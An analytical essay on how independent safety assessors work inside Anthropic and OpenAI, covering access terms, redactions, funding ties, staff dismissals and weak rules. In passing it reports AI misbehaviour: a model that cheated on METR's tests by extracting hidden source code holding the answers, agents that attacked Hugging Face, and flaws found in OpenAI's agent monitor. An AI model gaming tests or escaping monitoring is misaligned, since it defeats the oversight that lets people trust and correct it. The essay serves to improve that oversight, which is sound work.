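Anthropic's other two assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's announcement originally put SecureBio in the lowest tier, but Soni notes in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* that the company later deleted that statement. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test models and assess whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic named Faculty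 as its first embedded evaluator in September, the two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learn how its models work.

Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Trying out a new assessor before giving it the company's secrets is reasonable, but an assessor that hopes for more access and freedom to publish has a reason to please the company it is reviewing, even if nobody offers it money. Someone other than Anthropic's management could decide whether to expand an assessor's rights.

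Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board, is a candidate for that role because it can request an external review of the risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi notes that the trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time. If the trust commissioned a review, the managers whose work was under review would no longer choose the reviewer, though the reviewer would still not be independent of Anthropic as a whole.

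### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for what it calls a first phase. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced.

Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess.

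METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing on what it will cover.

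Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings.

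| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR; a reviewer should ask to see the contracts of the other three |
| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with named exceptions | Selected models, data and records for each task |
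| Whom may it interview? | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request |
| Who holds the raw evidence? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, within narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Can it say that it was refused? | Yes, it can challenge redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

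OpenAI's critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four auditors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. Zvi adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

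OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the assessors will have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. Some of that access may indeed be deep, since OpenAI lists source code, model checkpoints and training data among the resources assessors can receive, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, while Anthropic normally keeps its model architecture from METR.

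The critics are still right about the promise, because an employee can follow a suspicion from one project to another and ask a colleague about it informally, and OpenAI's assessors cannot. Altman had set the standard himself, so the lack of an industry standard does not explain the gap. Apollo Research's list of posts shows that Apollo had also argued in September, before it signed, that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

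Apollo's rule on interviews can also expose employees who talk to it. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week in March. If the logs don't show this, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing, and OpenAI then learns that somebody talked. If only three people knew about the monitor, OpenAI can also narrow down who it was. Apollo could protect the engineer by asking OpenAI to confirm many facts at once, including some that Apollo already knows from documents.

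### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees have a recent reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. In October, the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in an outside inquiry into one of its incidents. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators.

According to Zvi, the stated reason for the OpenAI dismissals was that the employees had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, and an assessor's access does not entitle employees to share whatever they like. If staff could ignore the agreed limits whenever they thought safety required it, developers would become more reluctant to admit outsiders.

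The three researchers say the November terms retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalls that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak, in a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

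These criticisms concern the terms and do not settle whether the three broke a rule. Dismissed employees may also judge their former employer harshly. Settling the dispute requires knowing what the three shared, who had authorised it, and whether OpenAI had punished similar disclosures before. A neutral person could establish this from the messages and the written policy without publishing either. Until someone does, the dismissals are not proof of retaliation, but they could discourage other employees from helping assessors even if OpenAI acted fairly.

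### What earlier assessments could see and say

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the post. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

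The evaluation also shows why a second assessor would need the raw evidence. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and said none was robust. An assessor that wanted to please or alarm its readers could have published only one figure, and nobody could have challenged it without seeing the attempts.

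In July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, investigated. Their planned two days at OpenAI grew to six over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The investigators had to notice the gaps themselves, though this does not show that OpenAI hid anything. If the agents' software had recorded a hash of each transcript in a witnessed log when the transcript was created, the investigators could have counted the missing ones on the first day.

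There was too much material for three people to read. They wrote in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

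People can check such agents by rereading a random sample of the transcripts. If the agents misread 2% of them, a person who rereads 150 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A report could publish the number reread and the errors found, so readers know how much to trust the rest. It should also name the models that did the reading, since a model from the same family as the agents under investigation may share their blind spots.

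At about the same time, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

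| Work | Developer's power over the published text | What the assessor could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | OpenAI had to approve the post | That approval was necessary, and what it covered |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | OpenAI redacted non-public information | How OpenAI's feedback had affected the report |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, October | A broad summary only, with redactions | Nothing about particular redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
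| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That it had done so, and whether findings depended on the redacted material |

OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether the company made major redactions, but the agreement for the October review, a pilot, did not let them do so independently. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

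### The redacted evidence at Anthropic

The November study had better terms, but readers still could not check most of the evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, but called this estimate very uncertain.

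METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A reader who saw the same data might therefore reach a different conclusion without anyone having been dishonest.

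Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what is driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. That is a serious reason to withhold some details from the public, but not from a second assessor, who could read them on Anthropic's premises and then say whether METR's conclusion follows.

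METR could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each redacted passage beside the gap in the text. If Anthropic later released a passage, or a regulator obtained it, readers could then confirm that METR had written those words in November. METR would need to check that its agreement with Anthropic allows this.

### Donations, free access and other ties

METR is funded by donors and accepts no payment for this work, so it avoids the usual conflict of an auditor whose client pays its fees. In August 2026, it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. METR states on its donation page that it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. That sentence does not mention investors or former employees who still own shares, so a reviewer should ask how the rule applies to them.

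METR accepts free access to models and free tokens (the units by which developers charge for a model's use) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. METR cannot test an unreleased model without access to it. Free tokens for other work are closer to a gift, and METR could make its financial tie to these companies easier to judge by publishing what the tokens would have cost.

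Developers' permission to inspect their systems is probably worth more to METR than the tokens. METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can evaluate a closed model after its release without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's permission to inspect an unreleased model or an internal incident. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

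There is direct evidence that this affected at least one report. METR and Redwood said they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that when drafting, editing and redacting it, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Their concern was reasonable, since the public could end up knowing less if a report led every developer to stop inviting outsiders. But readers cannot tell how much milder the report became, and the same concern will arise in every inquiry that needs a developer's permission.

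Some of the other assessors have more conventional commercial interests. According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but after such an offer it also knows how much it might gain from OpenAI's goodwill. The two companies could rule out any acquisition until, say, two years after the assessment ends.

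Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders but also commits itself to a public purpose. A reviewer should ask who owns shares in Apollo and whether any of them also have a stake in OpenAI. For Faculty, the reviewer should ask how much of the revenue of its parent, Accenture, depends on advising businesses about Anthropic's products. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It could apply the same test to an evaluator's parent company.

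### The same assessors at rival companies

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Since March 2026 it has also tested the systems each uses to monitor its agents, evaluated a new model from each before release, and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Few organisations have the skills for this work. Working at several developers also lets METR ask each the same questions and notice when one does something unusually well or badly.

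METR used this approach in a joint exercise in early 2026. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about their use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants approved what non-public information the public report could disclose. The public could then compare developers with help from an assessor who had inside access, but each developer could still keep its own non-public information out of the public report.

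The drawback is that METR can become a common cause of failure. If its tests miss a certain kind of deception, they will miss it at both companies, and two clean reports will look like two independent confirmations. A dispute over one report could also make other developers wary of admitting METR. METR is also an attractive target for anyone who wants several developers' secrets. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

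Developers worry about this too. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having a developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Observation would protect secrets but could discourage staff from speaking freely. A ban on simultaneous work would still let METR keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, one of the two companies would lose its most experienced assessor, and a newcomer would need months to replace it.

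The small pool of assessors might be better used for back-checks like those in Gujarat. Apollo would repeat a random fifth of METR's tests at OpenAI, and METR would do the same for Apollo's. This would need little extra staff, but OpenAI would have to give both teams access to the same records, and two assessors who expect to check each other for years might go easy on each other.

### Collusion, dependence and restricted access

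Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier developer and an assessor secretly agreed to falsify or hide a finding. Some findings published by the assessor METR are awkward for developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News, METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much its progress was accelerating. These findings appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

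This is evidence against simple capture, in which an assessor writes whatever its host wants. It doesn't rule out a subtler deal, in which a developer tolerates moderate criticism to make a false reassurance on another subject more believable. The motive could be strong, since a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $1 billion if a worrying report reduced its value by 0.1%. That is about 14 times the $71 million that METR raised in six months. No one has reported such a deal, and although the incentive is a reason to have safeguards, it isn't evidence that anyone has acted on it.

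Assessors' dependence on developers is much better established than bribery. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, decide what they can see, and can decline to invite them back. An honest assessor can therefore still hesitate over a harsh sentence, and METR and Redwood have described doing something close to this. The remedy is to give assessors access that the developer cannot end because it dislikes a report, for example through a fixed-term contract with an outside arbitrator. A penalty for bribery would not help, because an assessor can hesitate in this way without being bribed.

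The companies and assessors both acknowledge the restrictions on access, which affect how to read even an honest report. If METR finds nothing alarming in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, readers learn little about other runs. If Transluce finds a serious problem in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the public may not hear of it from Transluce. Before reading an assessor's conclusions, readers should therefore look for a list of the questions it could not answer, and be suspicious if there is none.

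Even a full list of that kind would not reveal records that the developer had left out. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's give METR or Apollo an outside record they could use to check for omissions.

### What the rules require

The public rules leave most of the seven questions to the developers. In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Under the present wording, a developer could argue that a week with a finished model is appropriate, even if the evaluator disagreed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose a common way of describing types and levels of access, which would at least let readers compare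 evaluations.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, is even vaguer. The single-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but according to Reuters it does not say how the reviews should work. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, because a developer can pick its own assessors and limit their questions without breaking any rule in the accord about how to conduct a review.

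Stricter requirements may also come from state measures, namely Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act, and California's AB 1405 and SB 813. A reviewer should check whether each is in force, whether it requires an outside audit, whether it bars auditors from having financial ties to the developer or later working for it, and whether any official receives the unredacted report. A law that requires an audit but lets the developer choose, pay and restrict the auditor would add little to the present arrangements.

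In the meantime, assessors have tried to set conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. These proposals give assessors some leverage if the few qualified ones all refuse worse terms, but a developer can still look for a less demanding assessor.

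Courts can order a developer to produce records that assessors can only request. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reports. OpenAI can contest the allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order the company to produce records, and OpenAI cannot simply narrow the scope as it did with METR. A lawsuit is slow and usually begins after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for an audit, but it gives a developer a reason not to mislead its auditors about records that may later come out.

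*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, offers a way to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it is the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing organisation that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, and it defines four AI Assurance Levels. These range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

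Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI rank near the bottom of that range. METR's work at Anthropic ranks higher because its team has broader access and stronger publication rights, but it is still well short of the top because METR reads records that Anthropic produces, on hardware that Anthropic supplies. For its assessment to withstand deception by Anthropic, METR would need evidence that Anthropic could not alter or select, such as a cloud provider's usage records and hashes that outside witnesses signed before the assessment began, with a public random number determining which records to open.
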